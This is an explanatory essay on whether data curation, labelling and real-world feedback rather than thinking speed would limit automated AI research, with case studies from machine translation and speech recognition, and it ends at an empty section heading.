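# Whether data curation, rather than thinking speed, would limit automated AI research

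## What it would mean for data to limit AI research

Automated AI research is research on artificial intelligence done by AI systems, from proposing an idea to writing the code, running the experiment and interpreting the result. AI companies already use their own models for parts of this work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with researchers and forecasters, found that each generation of models takes on new parts of it. Participants disagreed about what would happen if models did all of it. Some expected very fast progress, while others expected progress to level off when it reached a part of the work that AI could not speed up. Compute, the computing work that goes into training, running and testing AI systems, is usually suspected to be that part. Data is another candidate, but it is harder to define because the word covers several different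 things.

Suppose a laboratory gains a million AI researchers overnight. The figure is plausible. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI's computers could run about 7 million digital workers, counting only the tasks that AI can already do. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, pictured millions of copies of one model working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. By the next morning, the new researchers have read every paper and experiment log in the laboratory and have a long list of things to try. Some of these would need weeks of chip time, and others would need data that the laboratory doesn't have, such as recordings of an accountant closing the books, doctors' verdicts on ten thousand answers, or a month of a robot arm dropping cups.

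Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews on nearly this question with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In the scenario, 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research reasoning, while compute keeps growing at its usual rate. The five guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Most attributed the limit to the time experiments take to run. One pointed to the physical-world data that robotics lacks, which would arrive very slowly compared with the pace of reasoning. The evidence is thin, since it comes from five people in the interviewers' own networks in March 2024, but even the highest guess leaves a 45-fold gap between the increase in reasoning and the increase in progress to explain.

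"Thinking speed" here means the amount of research reasoning available per month, whether it comes from faster minds or from more of them. The two sources are not equivalent. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams can duplicate each other's work and that many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A million researchers who kept duplicating each other's work would make slow progress even if data were no constraint. The simplest way to isolate the effect of data is to assume the researchers coordinate perfectly and ask what still slows them down.

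The effect of more thinking on AI research is easier to judge by imagining less of it. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a laboratory with fewer researchers and less time than today's, but the same total compute. The further behind someone expects this laboratory to fall, the more they should expect to gain from adding researchers and time. A similar test for data is to imagine a laboratory that keeps its staff and chips but loses every dataset newer than 2019, and to ask how much of the progress since then it could have made.

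### Compute, algorithms and data

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three inputs to progress at the frontier. More compute lets developers train larger models on more examples. Better algorithms get more performance out of the same compute. Data is the information models learn from: text, images, recordings, and synthetic data, which models produce. For the models that use the most compute, training compute has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six a year.

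Estimates of algorithmic progress can include gains from better data. Researchers usually collect the training compute, test scores and release dates of released models, then work out how quickly the compute needed for a given score falls. If a new method needs a third of the compute to match the old result, its compute multiplier is three. But the calculation doesn't account for the quality of the training data, so when a developer gets better scores from the same compute by replacing raw web pages with carefully filtered ones, the gain counts as algorithmic progress. For this reason, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats the term as something of a misnomer and instead uses "software progress", which means reaching the same capability with less training compute through better algorithms or better data.

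Counting better data and better algorithms together did little harm while forecasters only wanted to estimate total progress. The distinction matters once they ask how a million extra automated researchers would change that total, because more thinking produces ideas for algorithms but does not obviously produce training data such as recordings of accountants at work.

Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters should model compute, algorithms and data as three separate terms. The main evidence is that Qwen3, an open model from 2025, performs far better than Llama 2, an open model from 2023, despite having nearly the same architecture and training set-up. Beren credits the data, above all the synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions in Qwen3's training. Beren admits that this judgement rests on experience, and the comparison doesn't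 isolate data quality, because Qwen3's dataset is bigger as well as better, and training on more data takes more compute. Epoch AI also leans towards crediting data, but notes that some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data and still measured very fast progress. To settle the question, Beren proposes an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient of training and holds the rest fixed. Researchers would train a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, with the same compute, to see where the gain comes from.

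### Three things that people call data

Data curation means finding, extracting, filtering, mixing and commissioning the material on which developers train a model. Most of the raw material for language models comes from the web, and engineers choose what to use. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes how they have changed the way they choose. OpenWebText, a public dataset from 2019, consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) after filtering. By 2025 the makers of datasets such as UltraFineWeb were starting from scrapes of the whole internet and picking pages with a classifier, a program trained to predict which text would improve a model.

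Thinking faster does yield more data curation. Dwarkesh relays AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could test curation choices by training models on different data and seeing how they perform. According to Toner and colleagues, language models already do much of the filtering that once needed human judges. But the million automated researchers would still be limited, because every test uses compute and filtering doesn't add new pages to the web.

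Labelling means attaching the right answer, a rating or a demonstration to an example, and the people who do it have become expensive. Beren puts the revenue of two labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, most of it from large AI laboratories, and describes doctors and PhDs writing questions and worked answers to order. Whether faster thinking yields more labels depends on what the label contains. If an AI system already knows the answer, or can check it, a million copies of the system can produce labels continuously. One company employee at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe had used AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, which are simulated tasks with a scoring rule in which a model practises. But if the label contains something the system lacks, such as how an experienced surgeon decides when to stop, the laboratory has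 to ask the surgeon, who works at human speed. The laboratory can pay more surgeons to answer at once, up to a point, and can use more thinking to get more out of each answer.

Real-world feedback is information about a system's performance that arrives only when someone uses or tests it outside the computer. It can come from customers, roads, factories or living cells. Amodei observes that cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and that particle physicists, though ingenious, lack the accelerator data to choose between all their theories. The researcher who raised the point in Forethought's interviews also mentioned protein folding and the control of fusion reactors. Faster thinking doesn't directly produce more of this feedback, but it can help by choosing more informative tests, replacing some tests with simulations or designing faster laboratories. Amodei expects intelligence to find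 more and more of these workarounds over time. However, someone has to check each workaround against real-world results, which uses some of the feedback it was meant to save.

AI research has an advantage here because a laboratory can often test a new training method on its own machines. For that reason, Toner and colleagues think companies could conceivably automate AI research completely and then run short of "last-mile" data, the task-specific records needed to make the resulting systems useful in other industries. A shortage of data could therefore limit the research itself, or only later limit what the systems can do elsewhere.

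### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides data shortages into three kinds, a division it credits to Herbie Bradley. A shortage of quantity means needing more of the kind of data one already has. A shortage of quality means needing better examples of the same skills. A shortage of coverage means that the knowledge or skill does not appear in the data at all.

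Data can fall short in quantity, quality or coverage. Someone learning to cook from recipe cards lacks quantity if she has four good soup recipes and would like forty. She lacks quality if half her cards give the wrong oven temperature, and ten cards from a careful cook would be more useful. She lacks coverage if she has photographs of finished soufflés but no instructions for making one, and more photographs won't help. For a language model, Forethought's examples of the missing data are more Wikipedia text (quantity), step-by-step expert solutions to hard mathematics problems (quality), and a record of an expert building a financial model in Excel where the earlier data showed only the finished spreadsheet (coverage).

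Extra thinking helps more with quantity and quality than with coverage. Researchers can make up for missing quantity by inventing methods that learn as much from less data. They can raise quality by filtering, or by having an AI system deliberate at length over each example. Gaps in coverage are harder to fill by thinking alone. A cook who understands eggs and heat may work out how to make a soufflé by trial and error, but she has to bake some and see the results, which is real-world feedback. She could also ask someone who knows, which is labelling. The records of AI research have a similar gap. Forethought notes that data on coding is abundant, while data that demonstrates good research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running, is scarce.

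### What a slow part costs

An input is a bottleneck when more of everything else hardly speeds up the whole. Computer scientists have a formula for this, Amdahl's law, which *AI’s most important number has never been measured* traces to a four-page paper of 1967 on parallel processors. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific progress. Say a project used to take one year. A share *s* of that year went on work that nobody can accelerate, such as waiting for labels or for road tests. The remaining share, 1 − *s*, now goes *k* times faster and takes (1 − *s*)/*k* of a year. The new length is the sum of the two, and dividing the old length by the new one gives

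speed-up = 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

If thinking becomes 100 times faster (*k* = 100) but 30% of the work cannot be accelerated, the project takes 0.3 + 0.007 = 0.307 years, a speed-up of about 3.3. If only 5% cannot be accelerated, it takes 0.05 + 0.0095 = 0.0595 years, a speed-up of about 17. Even faster thinking then adds little, because the speed-up can never exceed 1/*s*. With *s* = 0.3, infinitely fast thinking would raise it from 3.26 to 3.33. A laboratory in that position falls far short of what its researchers could do, but it still completes a decade's work in about three years.

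The formula can also be applied to the guesses from Forethought's interviews. With *k* = 900, a speed-up of 20 would mean that about 5% of the work can't be accelerated, and a speed-up of 2 that about half can't. The researchers were guessing and mostly had compute in mind, so these percentages don't measure data's share.

Amdahl's law takes *s* as given, which is doubtful in both directions. Researchers with unlimited thinking would drift towards projects that need little from outside, and the interviewees mentioned several, such as better prompts and synthetic data. On the other hand, Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which each round of automation uncovers new kinds of work that only people can do. The formula also assumes that extra thinking is no substitute at all for the slow part. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a more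 flexible model, in which a parameter θ sets how badly a weak task drags down the others. If the effort on each task stays fixed, Jones's rule for combining tasks gives

speed-up = (*s* + (1 − *s*)*k*^θ)^(1/θ).

At θ = −1 this is Amdahl's law, and the example with *s* = 0.3 and *k* = 100 again gives a speed-up of 3.3. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the slowest task determines the overall speed and the speed-up shrinks to 1, which is no gain. As θ rises towards 0, fast tasks compensate more for slow ones and the speed-up approaches 25. For data, θ measures how far thinking can substitute for examples the laboratory does not have.

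The discussion so far has assumed that the million researchers arrive once and never improve, but they might also improve their own software. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". In a software intelligence explosion, this happens without new hardware. AI systems improve their own software, which produces better or more numerous AI researchers, who then improve the software again, each round faster than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts techniques for obtaining good data as part of software, and the two major obstacles it examines are limited compute and the months that training takes. In 2026, Forethought returned to the question of data and concluded that data bottlenecks would slow such an explosion but not prevent it.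 That conclusion depends on how much past software progress came from sources that AI systems could replace by thinking.

The history of AI offers some evidence on whether data would limit automated research, but it is easy to misread. A field may have advanced by collecting more data because that was easier than finding better methods, and a million free researchers would make the reverse true. An algorithm may also get the credit for an advance that had to wait years for enough examples. For each advance, we therefore need to know what changed when it happened and whether faster thinking could have produced that change.

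## Machine translation

Machine translation, the automatic translation of text or speech, is convenient for studying the effect of data because languages differ enormously in how much text they have. Engineers can train similar models on different amounts of parallel text, which consists of sentences paired with their translations, and compare the results. They can use hundreds of millions of sentence pairs for English and German, or a thousand for English and Odia, a language of eastern India.

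In the 2000s, the leading systems counted how often a phrase in one language lined up with a phrase in the other across large collections of parallel text, such as the proceedings of multilingual parliaments, and then combined the most likely phrases. They also used ordinary text in the target language to choose fluent wording. Neural networks replaced these systems in the mid-2010s. A neural system learns to map a whole sentence to a whole translation, and one network can serve many languages, so training on Spanish sentence pairs can improve its Catalan. At first, neural systems learned almost entirely from parallel text. In 2016, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch introduced back-translation, which let these systems also learn from ordinary text in the target language. For example, a German-to-English model translates German sentences that people wrote into English. An English-to-German model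 then trains with the machine's English as the input and the human German as the target output.

General language models further reduced the dependence on translated pairs, since they learn by predicting text in many languages, most of it without a translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on that year's contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where most of the 36 entries used such models, usually after some extra training on translation. Credit for this history is hard to divide between algorithms and data, because back-translation, for example, is an algorithm whose value comes from the text it makes usable.

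### How much data it takes to halve the error

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training set grows. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured such curves in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) for four fields: machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each field, they chose a leading type of model and a large dataset, which they shuffled and divided into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before. They trained models of several sizes on each subset, then scored the best model from each subset on the same held-out examples. The translation dataset contained 4.5 million German–English pairs. The experiments across all four fields took roughly 50 years of processor time.

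In every field, the error fell along a power law,

ε(*m*) = α · *m*^(−β),

where *m* is the number of training examples, α sets the height of the curve and the exponent β sets its steepness. Halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times the data. For translation, β was about 0.128, which gives 2^7.8, or about 225 times the data. For speech recognition it was 0.299, and about 10 times the data would do.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent β | Data to halve the error |
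|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Language modelling, by word | cross-entropy | 0.066 | 39,000 times |
| Language modelling, by character | cross-entropy | 0.094–0.095 | 1,400–1,600 times |
| Image classification, first guess | wrong labels | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Image classification, best of five guesses | wrong labels | 0.488 | 4 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |

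The rows are not strictly comparable. Cross-entropy measures how little probability a model gives to the word or character that comes next. Some of any text is unpredictable, so a language model's cross-entropy may stop falling long before it has halved. The power law also holds only over the middle of the curve. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image models did no better than guessing, and with enough data, Hestness and colleagues expected every curve to flatten out at a level of error that more data could not reduce. Older theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, at which four times or twice the data would halve the error, and nobody could explain why the measured exponents were so much smaller.

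Better architectures lowered these curves without making them steeper. In word-level language modelling, two quite different network designs had exponents within 1% of each other, and in speech recognition the exponents of two designs were within 0.7%. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, lowered the character-level curve by about 5% but barely changed its slope. The team had not yet found anything that changed an exponent.

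In machine translation, a good idea can substitute for a lot of data, because error falls slowly as the dataset grows. An idea that cut translation errors by 10% at every dataset size would be worth (1/0.9)^(1/0.128), or about 2.3 times the data. In speech recognition, where error falls faster with more data, the same 10% cut would be worth only 1.4 times the data. Ten such ideas in translation, if researchers could keep finding them, would combine to match a nearly 3,800-fold increase in data. However, they would not make the next doubling of data any more useful.

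If the curves for two designs are parallel, one beats the other by the same proportion at every dataset size, so researchers can compare them on a small dataset. This takes little compute, so a million automated researchers could try a great many designs. Hestness and colleagues warn that a badly tuned model trained on a small dataset may do no better than guessing, which would make a good design look like a failure.

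### When better data is worth more data

The Baidu team tested only one translation architecture, and its 0.128 is a projection. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, looked at translation alone and went much further, training models on 500,000 to 512 million English–German sentence pairs. They measured 20 learning curves with ten dataset sizes each. For a model of fixed size, the results fit the law

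*L*(*D*) = α(1/*D* + *C*)^*p*.

Here *L* is the model's loss, which is high when the model assigns low probability to a correct translation, and *D* is the number of sentence pairs in millions. As before, α sets the height of the curve and *p* is the exponent. The constant *C* represents the model's limited capacity and shrinks as the model gets bigger.

When *D* is small, 1/*D* is much larger than *C*, and the law reduces to α · *D*^(−*p*). Data is then the limit, and a bigger model hardly helps. When *D* is large, 1/*D* is close to zero and the loss approaches α · *C*^*p*, so reducing it much further takes a bigger model and therefore more compute. The changeover comes at around *D* = 1/*C*, which was about 18 million pairs for the study's standard model (*C* = 0.057). On the fitted values (α = 1.969, *p* = 0.285), going from 1 million to 10 million pairs cuts the loss from 2.00 to 1.16,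 while going from 100 million to 512 million cuts it only from 0.91 to 0.88. A laboratory that already had 100 million pairs would gain almost nothing by hiring translators until it had trained a larger model.

The exponent of 0.285 is more than twice the 0.128 that Hestness and colleagues projected. At 0.285, halving the loss in the data-limited regime takes about 11 times as much data, compared with 225 times at 0.128. Part of the difference comes from the measure, since Hestness and colleagues counted incorrect tokens. Part comes from the curve fitting, since they got 0.128 from a line through the best model at each dataset size. When they held model size fixed and allowed for a floor on the error, much as Bansal and colleagues did, they got exponents of 0.30 and 0.36. The figure of 225 is therefore rough.

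Bansal and colleagues then varied the architecture and the quality of the data, and found that a common exponent still fit. If two set-ups differ only in α, the worse one can catch up in the data-limited regime by using a constant multiple of the data, (α₁/α₂)^(1/*p*). Take their test on ParaCrawl, a collection of sentence pairs from the web. The raw pairs gave α = 2.501. After a program called Bicleaner had thrown out the pairs that looked least like translations of each other, α was 2.130. With *p* = 0.278, the multiple is

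(2.501/2.130)^(1/0.278) = 1.174^3.6 ≈ 1.8.

One million filtered pairs were thus worth about 1.8 million unfiltered ones. But Bicleaner kept only about 300 million of the 750 million pairs, so a laboratory needs 2.5 million raw pairs to get one million clean ones. By the same formula, training on all 2.5 million would have produced a better model. Filtering here saved compute rather than data. It makes sense when text is plentiful and training time is limited, as is often the case for language models trained on the web. On the largest datasets, the filtered and unfiltered versions converged to the same loss.

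The difference between architectures was even smaller. Using an older design, the LSTM, for the half of the network that produces the translation lowered performance by an amount that about 8% more data would offset.

Some kinds of bad data were harder to make up for. The team damaged clean sentence pairs by garbling characters, deleting words and matching sentences with the wrong translations. The exponent stayed the same, but the loss settled at a higher level, and adding more damaged data did not bring it down to the level reached with clean data. Damage to the German sentences the model learned to produce did more harm than damage to the English sentences it was given. This helps explain why back-translation works, since its mistakes are in the input.

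Of the changes tested, only back-translation made the curve of loss against data clearly shallower. Replacing the English half of every pair with a machine translation of the German lowered the exponent from about 0.27 to about 0.2, so halving the loss would take 32 times the data instead of 13. Because the slopes differ, the number of synthetic pairs needed to match one human pair grows as the model has to get better. A larger German-to-English model wrote better English and lowered the curve, but it did not restore the original slope. This is the study's least encouraging result for anyone hoping that smarter models will write their own training data, though the test was harsh, because practitioners usually add synthetic pairs to human ones instead of replacing them.

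### Learning from eBay's customers

A translation service in daily use produces user feedback as a by-product. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tried to use this feedback at the online marketplace eBay. They started with about 148,000 star ratings that shoppers had given to Spanish translations of 69,000 product titles. Half the titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated a sample of 1,000 titles again, their scores did not correlate with the shoppers' scores (−0.05), and the experts did not agree much with each other. One translated title for bean seeds got one star from shoppers and 4.66 from the experts, possibly because the shoppers were rating the photograph or the product instead of the translation.

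Training directly on the star ratings did not improve the model. It scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, before this training and 28.2 after. The score was also 28.2 when the researchers replaced the ratings with random ones.

Search behaviour was more useful. When a shopper types a query in Spanish, eBay translates it into English, finds products, and translates their titles into Spanish. The shopper then clicks on one of the titles. The click suggests that the shopper wanted that product, so the query probably contains good Spanish words for it. The team took 164,000 of these clicks and rewarded the model for using the shopper's own words. The share of query words that appeared in the translated titles rose from 46% to 68%, and BLEU rose to 34.5.

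Most of this gain, however, came from training on product titles, which the original model had never seen, rather than from the feedback. A model trained on the same 164,000 logged machine translations, but without data on what shoppers did with them, reached 34.4 on BLEU and 63% on query words. Using the clicks improved word choice by about five percentage points, but only because someone had worked out what could be learned from clicks but not from star ratings. Faster thinking would produce more ideas of that kind from the same logs.

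Professional raters are not a reliable standard either. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports low agreement among raters who marked errors in detail, whether people or language models. On some tasks, the models agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other. A laboratory could get judgements much faster by giving those tasks to models, but the judgements would be about as noisy as before.

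### Languages with plenty of text

For the best-served languages, human translations may no longer be the standard to aim for. At the 2025 contest, professional annotators marked the errors in translations for 15 language pairs without assuming that the human version was correct. According to Kocmi and colleagues, the human translations made the top group in only six pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, did best overall and beat the other models in 14 pairs. Commissioned translators vary in skill, so these results don't show that the model is better than the best of them. But a laboratory that bought more translations of the same standard would often get examples worse than its own model's output. The systems still made errors with slang, misspellings, specialised terms and grammatical gender, so a laboratory could look for examples of those.

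Automated researchers would also need to know whether their systems were getting better. One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, ranked first in all but one language pair on automatic metrics, but human annotators placed it considerably below the best systems. Automated researchers optimizing a translator against such a metric could test thousands of versions in a day and end up with one that people liked less.

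Entries to the 2026 contest show how far thinking can now replace data. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a series of drafts, each meant to improve on earlier ones. Language models then compare the drafts in pairs, and the draft with the most wins becomes the translation. On the 2025 test set, choosing drafts this way worked clearly better than scoring each one separately.

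*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to rank that year's systems without comparing their output to a human translation. Machine translations that a person had corrected ranked first on average, while translations that people had written from scratch ranked in the middle. The corrected versions may have been more polished, or the model may have given higher scores to translations that stayed close to the original sentence and lower scores to freer ones. The model's scores can't show which explanation is right, so the paper leaves the question to the official human evaluation. In languages like German and Japanese, then, the work that still depends on people is mostly judging translations.

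### Languages with little text

The same contest added translation from English into Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). Languages like these have few speakers and little parallel text. Meta's translation system covers 1,600 of the world's 7,000 languages, including much smaller ones. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, found that translation quality shifted clearly at about a million parallel sentences and again at about 40,000, which is roughly a Bible plus one other source. For many of the languages, the Bible is the only parallel text, and a model that learns to write from it picks up an old, formal style.

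The team therefore paid for more. Linguists wrote 605 paragraphs, about 2,200 sentences, designed to cover 61 grammatical features, and professionals translated them into 109 languages to create a dataset called MeDLEy. An alternative is SMOL, a 2025 collection that Caswell and colleagues commissioned in over 100 languages. One part of SMOL contains web sentences that cover common English words, and the other contains short machine-written documents on varied topics. Alastruey and colleagues compared MeDLEy with each part of SMOL on five African languages, including Wolof and Yoruba. They gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters 215,000 tokens from each. The table shows scores on ChrF++, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

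| Extra training data | Tokens | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.5 | 14.5 |
| SMOL documents | 215,000 | 20.1 | 18.7 |
| SMOL sentences | 215,000 | 18.2 | 18.7 |
| MeDLEy | 215,000 | 19.6 | 20.4 |
| All three in full | 1.54 million | 28.1 | 29.0 |

Any of the three small datasets roughly doubled the score for translating from English, and the choice among them made a difference of two points at most. A million automated researchers could design datasets well, but here careful design mattered much less than having translations at all. The exception was NLLB, Meta's older translation system, which could already translate the languages. It started at 31.8 from English, and even the full collection only raised it to 34.7.

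The translations were hard to get. Alastruey and colleagues explain that in many small languages, the fluent speakers are older people in rural areas whose second language is the national one, while the younger people who know English have moved to the cities and speak the local language less well. Agencies that worked only from English charged more, delivered worse translations and failed to deliver much of what Meta had ordered. Results were better when translators could work from French, Spanish, Indonesian or Swahili.

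Meta's models are much better at reading rare languages than at writing them. For languages with between 1,000 and 40,000 parallel sentences, the main model scored 27.6 into English and 18.8 from English on a broader test. For the languages with the most data, the scores were 65.1 and 60.7. Scores in different target languages are only loosely comparable, but the gap is plausible because a model can often work out the gist of an unfamiliar language from related ones, as a Spanish speaker can with Portuguese, while writing it requires the actual words and endings. A larger model does not make up for this lack of coverage. Averaged over both directions, Meta's specialised model with 1 billion parameters scored 33.5, slightly ahead of a general Llama model with 70 billion, which scored 32.9.

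Contrary to that reasoning, Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026) found in *Back-Translation Still Matters* that thinking can be of considerable use to a language with only a thousand sentence pairs. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using 1,000 parallel pairs and 40,000 unpaired sentences each of English and of either Odia or Swahili. The model translated the unpaired sentences, then was trained to recover the human originals from its own translations. This beat training on 10,000 parallel pairs on all 16 measures, which covered both languages, both directions, two test sets and two metrics. On one metric, the score for translation into Odia was 42 with 1,000 pairs, 64 with 10,000 pairs, and 73 with 1,000 pairs and back-translation. Annotators who did not know which system had produced each translation also preferred back-translation in Odia and Sanskrit, though by a small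 margin over training on 10,000 pairs.

This result seems to conflict with that of Bansal and colleagues because the two studies asked different questions. Bansal and colleagues replaced human pairs with synthetic ones and found that the synthetic pairs helped less as the dataset grew. Bathla and colleagues added synthetic pairs to a very small dataset, where Bansal and colleagues also expected almost any back-translation to help. Human pairs were still valuable in the newer study. In a less resource-intensive version of the method, back-translation scored 66 for translation into Odia with 1,000 human pairs and 72 with 10,000. The returns from adding loose text also fell quickly, and doubling it from 40,000 to 80,000 sentences added less than two points.

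The method depends on human-written text. With no parallel pairs, the cheaper version scored 23, hardly better than the untrained model's 20, but with just 100 pairs it reached 58. The target sentences used in training must also always be written by a person. When the researchers trained the model on its own translations instead, it got worse, and after three rounds 99% of its "Odia" output contained no Odia script. Most of it was in English. Bathla and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model, which would start out better at Odia, might improve more from training on its own translations.

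Automated researchers could therefore do a lot for Odia immediately, because it has tens of thousands of written sentences to work with. Meta's back-translation experiments suggest that they could do less for the rarest languages. For languages with plenty of parallel text, scores kept rising as synthetic pairs grew to three quarters of the training mix. For the rarest languages, translation into English was best when synthetic pairs made up a fifth of the mix, and got worse beyond that. For a language with fewer than a hundred translated pairs and hardly any written text, the researchers would have to find speakers and ask them for translations, which Meta found can take a long time to arrange.

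## Speech recognition

Speech recognisers turn recorded speech into text. They traditionally learned from recordings matched with transcripts, but over the past decade researchers have found several ways to train them with fewer careful transcripts.

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate. It compares the system's output with a person's transcript and counts the words that the system got wrong (*W*), left out (*O*) and added (*A*). Dividing by the number of words in the person's transcript (*N*) gives

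word error rate = (*W* + *O* + *A*)/*N*.

If someone says "put the kettle on the stove" and the system writes "put the cattle on stove", one of the six words is wrong and another is missing, so the error rate is 33%. This measure also penalises harmless differences in style. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that standardising spelling and formatting before scoring reduced the measured error by up to half on several test sets.

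### Typing out what people said

Transcripts were expensive because someone had to listen and type. In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) describe a recogniser for English and Mandarin that they built at Baidu. To compare it with people, they paid crowd workers to transcribe clips of about 5 seconds, and the workers spent about 27 seconds on each. At that pace, one person working full time would need about 32 years to transcribe the 11,940 hours of English in the training set.

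Baidu avoided transcribing much of its English training data by hand. About half of the data was people reading aloud, so the text already existed. Another 3,600 hours came from long recordings with unreliable transcripts. An earlier model aligned the transcripts with the audio, and a program cut the recordings into clips of about 7 seconds. The team then paid people to transcribe several thousand clips, perhaps ten hours of speech, and used these to train a classifier to recognise bad matches. Filtering with the classifier lowered the error in the transcripts from 17% to 5% and kept more than half of the clips.

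To measure the value of more data, the team trained one model, with 68 million parameters, on random samples of the English set.

| Hours of transcribed speech | Error on ordinary speech | Error on noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

Increasing the training data from 120 to 1,200 hours of speech cut the error on ordinary speech by 53%, while going from 1,200 to 12,000 hours cut it by 39%. The second step took 10,800 extra hours, compared with 1,080 for the first. The corresponding learning-curve exponents are 0.33 and 0.21, and Hestness and colleagues later measured 0.299 for speech. The second reduction may be smaller partly because the model's size was held fixed. In a separate test on the full dataset, increasing a similar model from 18 million to 100 million parameters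 lowered the error from 10.6% to 7.8%.

Better designs also lowered the error. Adding layers and batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale, cut it from 13.6% to 9.5% without adding parameters. At the rate the error fell between 1,200 and 12,000 hours of training data, the same improvement would have taken about five times the data. But each design took three to five days to train on 8 or 16 graphics chips, so a million extra researchers would soon have been waiting for chips.

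### Learning from audio alone

Self-supervised learning trains a network on recordings without transcripts. In one version, wav2vec 2.0, a program hides stretches of the encoded audio, and the network has to tell the missing piece from decoys taken from elsewhere in the same recording. To do this well, it has to learn which sounds tend to follow which. Researchers then fine-tune the network on a small amount of transcribed speech to connect the sounds to letters.

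*wav2vec* (2019) describes an earlier version that learned from about 1,000 hours of untranscribed speech. The resulting recogniser had an error rate of 2.43% on newspaper text read aloud, against 3.1% for Deep Speech 2. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) pretrained a model on 53,000 hours of untranscribed speech. It then needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach error rates of 4.8% on a test set of clear audiobook recordings and 8.2% on a harder one. Deep Speech 2 had scored 5.3% and 13.3% on the same tests after training on about 70,000 times as much transcribed speech.

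More labels still helped, but less than before. *data2vec* (2022) reports results for a smaller wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on 960 hours of audio. On the clear recordings, its error was 9.1% with ten minutes of transcribed speech, 5.5% with one hour, 4.3% with ten hours and 3.4% with a hundred hours. Each of the last two tenfold increases cut the error by about a fifth. These systems also used a language model, trained on text written by people, to choose between similar-sounding words.

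Audiobooks proved easier to transcribe than other speech. Radford and colleagues compared their own system, Whisper, with a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on audiobooks. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on clear audiobook recordings, but on 13 other test sets, which included phone calls and meetings, Whisper averaged 12.8% and the wav2vec 2.0 model 29.3%. Self-supervised learning had greatly reduced the amount of labeled speech needed, but even hundreds of hours of audiobooks did not cover the ways people speak elsewhere.

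### Imperfect transcripts from the web

OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of web audio that already had transcripts. Radford and colleagues used an off-the-shelf architecture so that improvements in the model would not obscure the effect of the data. Their main new idea was to accept transcripts that nobody had checked so they could use far more of them.

The team still had to remove the worst transcripts. Many web transcripts came from older speech recognisers, which programs could detect because they often wrote entirely in capitals or never used commas. Other programs checked that the audio and the text were in the same language. After training an initial model, the researchers ranked the data sources by error rate and size and inspected the worst ones by hand. Some mistakes remained, such as 9,000 hours of what seemed to be Welsh speech with English translations,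 more than for French or Spanish, most of which was English audio with English captions.

More data brought diminishing returns in English. With 3,405 hours across all languages, a medium-sized Whisper model had an average error of 30.5% on English. The error fell to 14.4% with 13,621 hours and 10.9% with 54,486, but only to 9.9% with all 681,070. Radford and colleagues could not tell whether the model needed to be larger and trained for longer or whether more data would no longer help much. On 25 English recordings, professional transcribers were only slightly more accurate than the largest model, which suggests little room to improve on speech of that kind. Other languages had more room. Comparing languages, the team found that the error halved for every 16-fold increase in hours of training speech.

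### Transcripts from machines

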